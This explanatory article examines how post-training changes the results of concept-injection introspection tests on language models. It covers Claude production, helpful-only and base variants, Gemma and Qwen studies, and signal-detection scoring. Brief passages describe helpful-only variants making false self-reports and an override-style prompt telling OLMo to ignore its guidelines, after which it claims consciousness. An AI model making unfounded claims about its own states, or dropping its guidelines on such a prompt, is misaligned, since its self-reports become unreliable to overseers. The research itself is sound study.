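# How post-training changes the results of introspection tests on language models

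## What introspection tests measure, and how versions of one model differ

A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. If a user asks it what it is thinking about, it usually answers fluently, but the fluency is little evidence that the answer is accurate, because the training text is full of people describing their own minds. In an introspection test, the experimenter establishes some fact about the model's internal state, often by deliberately altering that state, and then checks whether the model's answer agrees with the fact.

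The result of an introspection test can depend on which version of a model is tested, even when the versions share most of their training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers at MIT and in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, compared two versions of Gemma 3 27B, an openly released model from Google. The researchers planted an artificial "thought" in the network on some trials but not others, and asked the model each time whether it detected anything. The base version, which Google had trained only to continue text, answered yes on about 40% of the trials with a planted thought and 42% of the trials without one, so its answers gave no indication of whether a thought had been planted. The chat version, which Google made by training the base version further, answered yes on about 39% of the trials with a planted thought and on none of the trials without one. The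 researchers had to give the base version the conversation as plain text because it has no chat format, but the chat version also raised no false alarms with plain text, so the format does not explain the difference in false alarms.

### From pretraining to a released model

Most companies disclose little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one family of models. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Two shorter phases follow, one on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. But a modern base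 model has already processed a good deal of assistant-like text. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token phase.

Post-training covers everything after that point which turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3 it has up to three stages, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for finding out whether a given text was in a model's training data, gives compact definitions of them:

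- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and a good response. The objective is still next-token prediction, now applied to the response.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. SFT supplies only examples to copy, whereas DPO also supplies examples to move away from.
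- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and strengthens those that earn a reward. In the Olmo recipe the reward often comes from a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many developers use a second model instead, which they have trained on human preferences.

Post-training takes far less time than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the base training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 47 days and its post-training at about nine. Even so, one base model can have many post-training variants, which are models that share that base but differ in their later training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, made up of the base model and twelve models trained from it by different routes. Six of the twelve skip SFT and DPO and go straight from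 the base model to reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" line, which answers directly, starts its SFT from a model that had already gone through SFT for step-by-step reasoning, so the two lines were not trained independently from the base model.

Claude models are trained in the same broad order, though less detail is public. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then trained them using human feedback and a set of written principles (its "Constitutional AI" method), and also trained selected character traits. It likewise describes pretraining followed by substantial post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

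Three kinds of Claude model matter for introspection tests. The base model is the starting point for the other two. The production model is post-trained from it and released to users. A helpful-only variant is post-trained from the same base model but not released, and its post-training aims to minimise refusals and puts less weight on harmlessness and honesty. Developers keep such variants largely for evaluating dangerous capabilities, since a production model would refuse many of the test questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first put online in October 2025, included helpful-only variants to separate what a model can do from the demeanour that post-training gives it. Some of these variants reported injected thoughts on trials where there were none.

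### Activations, layers and the residual stream

As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The computation passes through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what connects them as a "residual stream". For each token there is one vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It begins as a fixed code for the token. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer ℓ the vector is therefore a plain sum,

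h = (code for the token) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ),

and from the vector that leaves the final layer the model calculates how probable each possible next token is.

Each layer adds its output to a shared vector that it passes to the next layer, so an experimenter can change what later layers receive by adding an extra vector. If software adds one after layer 40, layer 41 receives it just as it receives the output of earlier layers, and the added vector persists through the remaining layers unless one of them cancels it.

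### Concept injection, step by step

Concept injection relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Adding the right vector therefore makes a concept more active in the network, whatever the conversation is about. Lindsey's main experiment uses 50 test words, including "bread".

The first job is to obtain a vector for bread. The experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at a chosen layer on the last token before the reply begins. That recording contains much that has nothing to do with bread: a user has made a request, the request asks for a description, a reply is due. The experimenter therefore makes the same recording for 100 baseline words (gondolas, vinegar, courage and so on) and subtracts their average:

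v = h("bread") − mean of h(baseline word) over the 100 baseline words.

The subtraction largely cancels whatever the requests have in common, leaving a vector that roughly represents bread. Lindsey concedes that such a vector may also carry other meanings for the model. The bread vector also comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so adding it pushes the model towards saying the word, which matters when interpreting the results.

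Next comes an unrelated conversation. The prompt introduces the speaker as a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's network and who will do so on half of the trials. Then it asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On an injection trial, software modifies the activations at the layer where the recording took place, starting just before the question and continuing through every token of the reply:

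h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model. In Claude Opus 4.1, the best results came from a layer about two thirds of the way up, at strengths 2 and 4. Weaker injections tend to produce a denial. In replies to stronger ones, the concept dominates. For example, a "dust" vector led the model to describe a speck of dust as if it were visible. At still higher strengths, the text becomes garbled. On control trials, the model gets the same question without an injection.

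Finally, another model, Claude Sonnet 4 in Lindsey's study, grades the reply. A reply succeeds if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, and then names the concept or something close to it. If the concept is bread, "Yes, I notice an injected thought about bread" would pass. A reply that reports a thought about the sea would fail, and so would one that denies any injection and then talks about baking. A reply that opens with the word "bread" fails even if it goes on to report an injected thought, because the model could be drawing on its own first word.

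The vectors might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make it say yes more often.

### Scoring the answers

Four quantities recur in this literature. The last column of the table gives the values that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B at strength 2. The figures at the start of this section are for strength 4.

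| Measure | Definition | Gemma 3 27B, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injection trials on which the model says it notices an injected thought | 10.8% |
| False-positive rate | Share of control trials on which it says so | 0.0% |
| Detection with identification | Share of injection trials on which it says so and names the right concept | 4.6% |
| Net score | Success rate on injection trials minus the false-positive rate | 10.8 or 4.6 points |

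A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate, as the base version of Gemma showed. Identification should be measured separately because it is less surprising than detection. If an experimenter adds a vector for "bread" late in the network, the model is likely to output the word "bread" whether or not anything in the network has detected the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures identification alone with a method called forced identification, in which the researchers begin the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence.

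The table gives two values for the net score because studies define success differently. The Gemma researchers count any detection, while Lindsey counts only detections that name the right concept. The choice matters most for models that say yes too readily. For example, a model might answer yes on 50% of injection trials and 30% of control trials, and name the right concept on 10% of injection trials. It would score +20 points by the first definition and −20 by the second, although its answers depend to some extent on the injection. A negative score by the stricter definition therefore does not show that a model detects nothing.

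### Four criteria for introspective awareness

A high score on an introspection test does not by itself show introspection. Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet. One is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims to know something it does not know. Another is grounding, meaning that the state must cause the description, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but its description is not grounded if it is only repeating a phrase from its training. The base version of Gemma also fails on grounding, because it answered yes at about the same rate whether or not anyone had tampered with the network.

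The third condition, internality, requires the influence to run inside the network and not through text that the model has already produced. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) cites "Golden Gate Claude" as a failure of this condition. In that earlier demonstration, researchers amplified the model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge constantly. It showed signs of recognising the obsession only after its own replies had mentioned the bridge repeatedly, by which point anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

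Lindsey's fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a particular state before or while reporting that state. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply to that question would, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate, the state caused it, and the cause was internal. But the network may not have represented the fact that a thought about love was present until the word came out, in which case the report fails the fourth condition.

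Concept injection addresses the first three conditions because the experimenter knows which concept is present, put it there, and discards replies that mention the word too early. Lindsey's evidence for the fourth is only indirect, and he says his experiments do not demonstrate it. He argues that a bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" but gives no obvious reason for it to answer the question with "yes", so a correct yes suggests an intermediate step in which the network registers something about its own state. That step might represent only that some activity does not fit the context, which a crude anomaly detector could also do. A model could therefore pass the test with far less than people usually mean by introspection, and Lindsey explicitly makes no claim about subjective experience.

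In the other main kind of test, self-prediction, researchers ask a model how it would respond to a prompt, then give it the prompt and compare its prediction with its actual response. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for access to current internal states, though other researchers define the word to cover both.

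## Three explanations for a difference between variants

When two post-training variants of one base model get different results on the same injection test, the cause must lie in their later training. But later training can change a result in several ways. It may build an ability to detect injections that the base model lacks. It may mask an ability that pretraining had already produced, or remove such a mask. Or it may leave the ability as it was and change only the reporting threshold, which is how much internal evidence a model needs before it says yes. The explanations make different predictions:

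| Explanation | The base model | Activations when a model wrongly answers "no" | The two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Says yes equally often with and without an injection, and has no mechanism for detecting one | No clear prediction | Detections pull away from false positives |
| Masking | Has the mechanism, whatever it answers | Clear signs of the injection, which later layers suppress | Removing the mask raises detections by more than a lower threshold would |
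| Threshold | Separates the two kinds of trial as well as its variants do | Some evidence, but less than the model needs for a "yes" | Detections and false positives rise and fall together |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, training might build a detector and also teach the model to deny having thoughts, so that the detector rarely affects the answer.

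### Evidence from inside the models

The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about equally often with and without an injection, as the building explanation predicts. But a base model might contain a detector and not be in the habit of using it to answer such questions, so its answers alone can't rule out masking. Lindsey found that Claude base models also did no better than chance, but he describes post-training as "eliciting" introspective awareness, which suggests the ability was already there.

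*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides more direct evidence by looking for the mechanism. It breaks the network's computation into small components, called features, and identifies a group in the later layers that push the answer towards "no". These "gate" features are active by default, and injections tend to switch them off. Resetting the gates on injection trials to the values they have without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base version, the most important gate responds much more weakly to injections. This is good evidence that post-training built at least part of the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the base version can't detect injections at all, because it might detect them without using these gates.

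The best evidence for masking comes from models that answer "no" while their intermediate layers favour "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They injected only during the opening exchange and stopped before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only through what it had stored about the earlier text. With a plain version of the question, the model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout step to the activations at intermediate layers, to estimate roughly what the model would say if it stopped at each layer. From about layer 48, "yes" was much more likely with an injection than without one. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank sharply in the last two or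 three.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the model wrongly denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. It fell again in the late layers. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose correct answer is no, so a general drift towards "yes" does not explain the result.

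Both studies tested only post-trained models. They show that a model can deny an injection despite internal evidence of it, but establishing that post-training caused the late suppression would require the same measurements on the base versions. A strict threshold for reporting an injection could also lead a model to answer "no" despite some internal evidence.

Evidence from probes is weaker. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a model's activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, yet probes recognised the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. This is not very surprising, because the experimenter had put the alteration there. The probes show that the information was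 available, but the models may have no mechanism that uses it. Ferrara describes the route from internal state to verbal report as missing, which is closer to the building explanation than to the masking one.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

Psychologists face the same problem when they study perception. Someone listening for a faint tone may report it more often because she hears better or because she is more willing to guess. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies around a low average on control trials and a higher average on injection trials. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds its reporting threshold. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

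d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate).

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a normal distribution below which that percentage of values falls, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

To see why the formula works, suppose the threshold is t standard deviations above the control average. The false-positive rate is the share of control trials above the threshold, so z(false-positive rate) = −t. The injection average is d′ standard deviations above the control average, so z(detection rate) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first z-value from the second gives d′ for any threshold.

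The table below illustrates this with figures calculated for three imaginary variants that all have a d′ of 1.5.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (t = 0) | 93% | 50% | 43 points |
| Neutral (t = 0.75) | 77% | 23% | 55 points |
| Strict (t = 2.33) | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

All three variants separate injection trials from control trials equally well, even though the lenient variant has the most detections and the neutral variant's net score is almost three times the strict variant's. A worse detector can even have a higher net score than a better one. A variant with a d′ of only 1.0 and a neutral threshold would have 69% detections, 31% false positives and a net score of 38 points, twice that of the strict variant.

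So we can't fairly compare variants by detection rate or net score when their thresholds differ. This matters for Claude because Lindsey ranks models by net score, and some helpful-only variants raise false alarms, while the production models raised none in his tests.

The base version of Gemma has detection and false-positive rates of about 40% and 42%, which give a d′ of roughly zero. At a d′ of zero, the two rates are equal at any threshold, so moving the threshold can't produce the chat version's 39% and 0%. Something else must have changed, whether post-training built the ability or unmasked it. The threshold explanation better fits the effect of removing the refusal direction, which raised the chat version's detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Lowering the threshold at a constant d′ of 1.8 would produce almost the same change, starting from a false-positive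 rate of about 0.1%.

Prompts can change both quantities without any training. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen-32B only that they might inject a concept into its activations, an injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document on how a model might detect an injection, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. If we treat these probabilities as rates, the document raised d′ from about 0.1 to about 2.2. A poetic text about attention made the model much more likely to say "yes" but no better at detecting injections. It raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without an injection, and an injection then lowered it.

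A single prompt may therefore suit one variant better than another. The document that helped Qwen-32B reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers need to try several prompts on each variant before attributing a difference between two variants to their training.

### Limits of d′

The formula assumes that the evidence is normally distributed and has the same variance on injection and control trials. It also pools all injected concepts into one distribution, which describes the data poorly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma's chat version detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none.

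Pooling trials across concepts can make the measured d′ depend on the threshold. Suppose that a model has a d′ of 3 for half of the concepts and 0 for the other half. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would detect 38% of all injections, and the formula would give a d′ of 2.0. With a false-positive rate of 23%, it would detect 61%, and the formula would give 1.0. The same model would look twice as sensitive under the strict threshold. Calculating d′ separately for each concept would avoid this but require many more trials.

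Another difficulty is that an injection may make a model more likely to say yes. Like Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain factual questions. They also asked Qwen3-235B other questions in the format of the injection test. At one combination of layer and strength, the model claimed on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the actual test question, so the bias does not explain all of its detections there. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Control trials without an injection do not measure this bias. A better baseline is to inject the concept and ask a similar question whose correct answer is no.

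A false-positive rate of zero is also a problem, because z(0%) is minus infinity. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false positives in 50 control trials with Llama, which is compatible with a true rate from zero to about 6%. At Llama's best average detection rate of 32%, a true false-positive rate of 6% would mean a d′ of 1.1, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 2.6. A variant with no false positives in a short test could therefore have ordinary or excellent sensitivity.

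Graded answers avoid some of these problems. If a model gives a confidence level, or the experimenter measures the probability of "yes", the experimenter can calculate how often a random injection trial scores higher than a random control trial. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on any one threshold. Ferrara reports both d′ and AUROC. One of his models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that he could score, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer was lower after an intervention and separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, so some evidence of the intervention was reaching the output.

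### Denials and affirmations as learned speech

Post-training also makes one character, the assistant, the default speaker and teaches it how to talk about itself, whereas a base model will write as any speaker. When the assistant answers "no" in an introspection test, the answer may be a learned response that doesn't depend on what is happening in the network.

In one of Lindsey's trials, a model injected with an "ocean" vector replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection clearly affected the reply, even though the model denied detecting it. Lindsey counts such replies as failures, but he acknowledges that the model may have some introspective mechanism that a tendency to refuse masks.

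In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced this kind of speech to post-training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens from before chatbots were common, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection. In the data used to post-train OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's models, it occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the SFT examples and about 4,900 times in the preference pairs.

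Šekrst then tested copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from successive stages of training. SFT raised the probability that "As an AI language model, I don't have" would continue with "feelings" from 0.1% to 25%. In answer to a direct question, the model claimed an inner life in 25% of replies before DPO and 12% after. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

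Šekrst argues that neither the default answer nor the one that appears once the guidelines are set aside is evidence of whether a model has inner states. Someone who thinks that models have them might take the second answer as the honest one, and a sceptic might take the first. But whoever ranks responses for preference training sees only the text, so the training would reward the same sentences whatever state the model was in. Šekrst also notes that Anthropic, in its published constitution, asks Claude to express uncertainty about its own consciousness, so an uncertain reply may be learned as well.

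DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, is more worried about denials. He surveyed 115 models, asking each to choose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, respond to it and then describe what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11% of their first replies and denied having experiences in 18% of the later descriptions. DeTure argues that companies have trained models to misdescribe themselves, and that a model trained this way can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else about itself. If he is right, a "no" on an injection test is poor evidence that the model detected nothing.

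But the survey covers only finished models, so it can't show which training produced the denials. It also treats a model's choice of prompt as proof of a preference, even though the model was asked to choose one. The survey cited research on introspection before the final questions, which could encourage affirmations just as training encourages denials.

If trained denials were hiding accurate reports, removing the denials should reveal them. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested this by injecting a vector that represents pain into Qwen2.5-7B. He used a small add-on, made by other researchers, that removes the model's habit of saying that an AI does not feel. The add-on moved the model's answers towards a single non-emotional response on every kind of trial, including those with no injection, and the model still did not name pain. This looks more like a change in what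 the model tends to say than the uncovering of hidden reports. The larger Qwen2.5-32B also named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials, with or without a similar add-on.

A model can report its internal state in words it learned from elsewhere. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and Šekrst takes their reports seriously because they vary with the underlying state. Lindsey calls this grounding in a model, and Šekrst accepts Lindsey's injection experiment as a genuine, though unreliable, example. The learned sentence "I detect an injected thought" can be a report if the model uses it when there is an injection and not otherwise. A variant's answers give no information about its state if it denies an injection on every trial or claims to notice one on every trial.

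Šekrst also requires that a report stay the same when only the framing of the question changes, and current models meet this requirement less well. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma's chat version raised no false alarms when the researchers removed the speaker labels or had the "user" report the injection. It did raise them when they turned the conversation into a dialogue between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state. A similar effect may explain the base version's false alarms. The model is told in the prompt that half of the trials will contain an injected thought, so if it is merely continuing a plausible transcript, it would probably write "yes" nearly half of the time.

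## Production, helpful-only and base versions of Claude

Lindsey's study appears to be the only published one in which production, helpful-only and base versions of Claude took the same introspection test. Lindsey tested nine production models, listed here from oldest to newest: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, an updated Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's names for its small, medium and large models.) Lindsey also tested helpful-only variants of these models and some base models.

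### Results of the injection test

Lindsey ran 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength, with concepts drawn at random from his list of 50 words. He then compared the models, each at the layer and strength that had worked best for it. He reports most results for individual variants in charts, without percentages in the text, so the summary below is largely qualitative.

| Version | Result |
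|---|---|
| Production Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials; no false positives in 100 control trials |
| The other seven production models | Lower success rates; no false positives in 100 control trials |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | Success rates clearly above their false-positive rates |
| Other helpful-only variants | High false-positive rates in some; no clear excess of successes reported |
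| Base models | Fairly high false-positive rates in general; no net score above zero |

The samples are too small to establish whether Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 is better. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 33%. A model with no false positives in 100 trials could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

Lindsey also injected concepts from five other lists of 50 into Opus 4.1, keeping the layer and strength fixed. The lists covered famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model had some successes with every list, and succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

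Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were also the most capable models in the study, and Lindsey suggests that introspection improves with general capability. But he found no strong relation between capability and introspection among the other models. He notes that the gaps between post-trained models could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Comparing a production model with its helpful-only variant avoids part of this problem, because both had the same pretraining.

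### Where helpful-only training helps and where it hurts

Lindsey writes in his overview that some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that helpful-only variants, which are trained to avoid refusals, perform better. This seems to conflict with his results section, where he reports that helpful-only variants sometimes have a high false-positive rate.

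The two statements are compatible because they largely concern different models. The three helpful-only variants that did well all belong to older models. If a production model tends to avoid discussing its thoughts, it will rarely say yes and will score close to zero. A helpful-only variant that answers more readily can then score higher, even if it makes some false claims.

Opus 4 had less to gain from being more willing to answer, because its production version already succeeded on about a fifth of the injection trials with no false positives. Its helpful-only variant did produce false positives, most often claiming to notice a thought about an apple or an elephant. Lindsey doesn't list this variant among those whose successes clearly outnumbered their false positives.

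Lindsey's interpretation of the older models' results is close to the masking explanation. He concludes that different kinds of post-training can differ in how well they elicit an underlying introspective ability. But a stricter reporting threshold alone would also make the production versions report few injections and raise no false alarms.

The building explanation is also possible, because a helpful-only variant's own post-training might happen to produce a better detector. Lindsey's success rates aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

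### Could injections simply make a model say yes?

If an injection made a model more likely to say yes to any question, one variant might have a higher success rate only because its answers are easier to disturb.

Lindsey's control with twenty unrelated questions counts against this for Opus 4.1. Half the questions are about the model itself, such as whether it gets tired or can predict the future. As the injections got stronger, the replies mentioned the concept more often, but the share of "yes" answers did not rise. At high strengths the replies became too incoherent to count as yes or no, but this did not happen at strength 2, which gave some of the best results in the main test.

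Another worry is that a "bread" vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so Opus 4.1 could talk about bread after either answer. Its detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the original result.

These controls make it unlikely that a general bias towards "yes" explains the result in Opus 4.1. They are less helpful for comparing variants, because Lindsey reports them only for that model. A helpful-only variant that already says yes too readily might react differently to the same disturbance.

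The twenty questions also have fairly clear answers. A slight bias towards "yes" won't make a model say that Australia is larger than Asia, but it might affect the answer when the model is asked about an injected thought and has little evidence either way. Lederman and Mahowald found such a bias in an open model when they put their questions in the format of the injection test.

Another of Lindsey's results shows how much the wording matters. He asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without telling it about injections. It said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% of 50 trials with one. Only two of the replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described grand concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure".

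The increase from 20% to 42% might reflect a vague kind of detection, or a bias towards "yes" on questions about experience. Either way, a production model with no false positives on the main prompt answered yes on 20% of control trials when Lindsey phrased the question differently, so its false positive rate depends on the prompt as well as on its post-training.

### How the scoring affects each version

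Lindsey's net score credits a "yes" on an injection trial only if the model names the right concept, but counts every "yes" on a control trial against it. If D is the detection rate, q is the share of detections in which the model names the right concept, and F is the false-positive rate, then

net score = D × q − F.

Because q can't be greater than 1, a positive score means that D is greater than F, so the model said yes more often with an injection than without one. The helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had positive scores, which is more impressive than only saying yes more often with an injection.

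We can infer much less from a score of zero or below. A variant that says yes on 40% of trials regardless of injections will score close to −40 points if it then guesses a word at random, because it will almost never guess right. If the injection steers it to the right word half of the time, it will score −20. So we should expect a model that can't detect injections to score zero only if it never raises false alarms.

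Random guesses would almost always be wrong. Lindsey lists nine things that models claimed to notice on control trials, including an umbrella, a carousel, paint and the colour blue, and none of the nine is among his 50 test words.

The penalty can be large enough to hide perfect detection. At strength 2, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B named the right concept in about 43% of its detections. If a helpful-only Claude detected every injection and named concepts equally well, but said yes on half of the control trials, its score would be 43 − 50 = −7 points.

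The same problem affects the base models. Their false-positive rates were generally high, so they could have scored zero or below even if injections made them say "yes" more often. Lindsey infers that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness. His data are consistent with that but don't establish that the base models were guessing. Gemma's base version said "yes" about as often without an injection as with one, which is more direct evidence of guessing because those rates count every "yes", whether or not the model named the concept.

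Lindsey accepts that a model may detect an injection without identifying it. He injected Opus 4.1 with random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and it detected them on 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, concept vectors multiplied by −1 worked about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases the model named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made up the content, but he thinks the detection may have been genuine. His net score does not count such detections.

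Another scoring rule may count against production models. A successful reply must also pass a test of coherence, and Lindsey instructs the grading model to fail any reply that "denies having thoughts or mental states or the ability to introspect". The rule makes sense for replies that refuse to answer. But a model might say that it has no thoughts in the human sense and then correctly report that something about bread has appeared in its processing, and the grader could fail that reply because of the disclaimer. Production models trained in ways that encourage such disclaimers would lose more successes to this rule than variants that speak freely about their thoughts.

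The two rules shift the results in opposite directions, and their net effect on any given pair of variants is unknown. It would be easy to find out, because the grader also judged separately whether each reply claimed to notice a thought. Those judgements alone would give a detection rate for each variant that could be compared directly with its false-positive rate.

### The effect of picking the best setting

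One reason to choose the best layer and strength for each model is that models differ in size and structure, so a layer that works for one may not work for another. But if an experimenter tries many settings and keeps the best, luck will inflate the result.

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5% at every setting, and the experimenter runs 50 trials at each of 40 settings, for example ten layers at four strengths each. The best of the 40 results would average about 13%. With a true rate of 20%, the best result would average about 33%. A model that never succeeds would still score 0%. Choosing the best result therefore raises scores most for models whose results vary most by chance, and it exaggerates the differences between models.

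Choosing the best layer and strength inflates the true-positive rate but not the false-positive rate, because control trials have no layer or strength to choose. The net score, which is the difference between the two rates, is therefore inflated too. This makes the base models' failure slightly more informative, because their net scores did not rise above zero even at their best settings.

Some of the excess in the helpful-only variants with positive results may be luck. Lindsey does not describe running fresh trials on these variants at the chosen settings, which would have removed the bias from choosing those settings. But in Opus 4.1, the tests with other lists of concepts used a layer and strength that he had already chosen. Opus 4.1's successes also peaked around one layer, whereas the best results would have been scattered across the network if they were due to luck alone.

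### What helpful-only training changes besides refusals

Even with perfect scoring, comparing a production model with its helpful-only variant would not isolate the effect of refusals, because helpful-only training also puts less emphasis on honesty. Either change could produce false positives. A model that avoids refusals might go along with the researcher's suggestion that there is a thought to detect, and one with less honesty training might be more willing to claim without evidence that it noticed something.

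If false positives come from a lack of refusals, a production model's zero false-positive rate may partly reflect a general unwillingness to accept strange premises. If they come from weaker honesty training, production training may have taught the model to check whether it has evidence before making a claim about itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require variants that differ in only one of these respects, such as a model trained to avoid refusals with the usual emphasis on honesty.

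Lindsey left the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 out of one of his later experiments because they did not follow the required answer format. This failure has no obvious connection to refusing requests or being honest, which suggests that the variants also differ from the production models in how well they follow instructions. That difference matters for any test that specifies how a model should answer.

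The injections may also differ between variants, because Lindsey makes the concept vectors from the activations of the model under test, and post-training can change those activations. Two variants may therefore receive different vectors for bread, and an injection at strength 2 may not be equally noticeable to both. Choosing the best strength for each variant only partly compensates for this.

Lindsey acknowledges that his set of models is "not well-controlled", since many factors differ between them, which makes it hard to pinpoint the cause of differences in performance. He also notes that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and that the results probably depend on them. His comparison is good evidence that post-training can substantially change the outcome of an injection test, but much weaker evidence about which part of post-training is responsible.

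### Three experiments that rely less on detecting an injection

Lindsey ran three other experiments on Claude, which are useful here because they differ in how much they depend on a model's willingness to say that something unusual is happening inside it.

In one experiment, he tested whether models can tell an injected thought from their text input. He gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected a concept only while the model was processing that sentence. He then asked which word the model thought about when it read the sentence. In a separate run with the same injection, he asked it to repeat the sentence. To succeed, a model had to repeat the sentence exactly and also give a word that a grading model, choosing from a list of ten concepts, matched to the injected one. Guessing would succeed at most 10% of the time.

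The question in this test assumes that the model is thinking of a word, so the model only has to name one and doesn't have to report anything unusual. Every model in the experiment performed well above chance, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. This suggests that the models that did poorly in the main test could still retrieve an injected concept when asked to name it.

But the model could name the concept by looking back at what it had stored about the sentence, without noticing that the concept didn't belong there. Lindsey also found that Opus models did substantially worse when he removed the instruction "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

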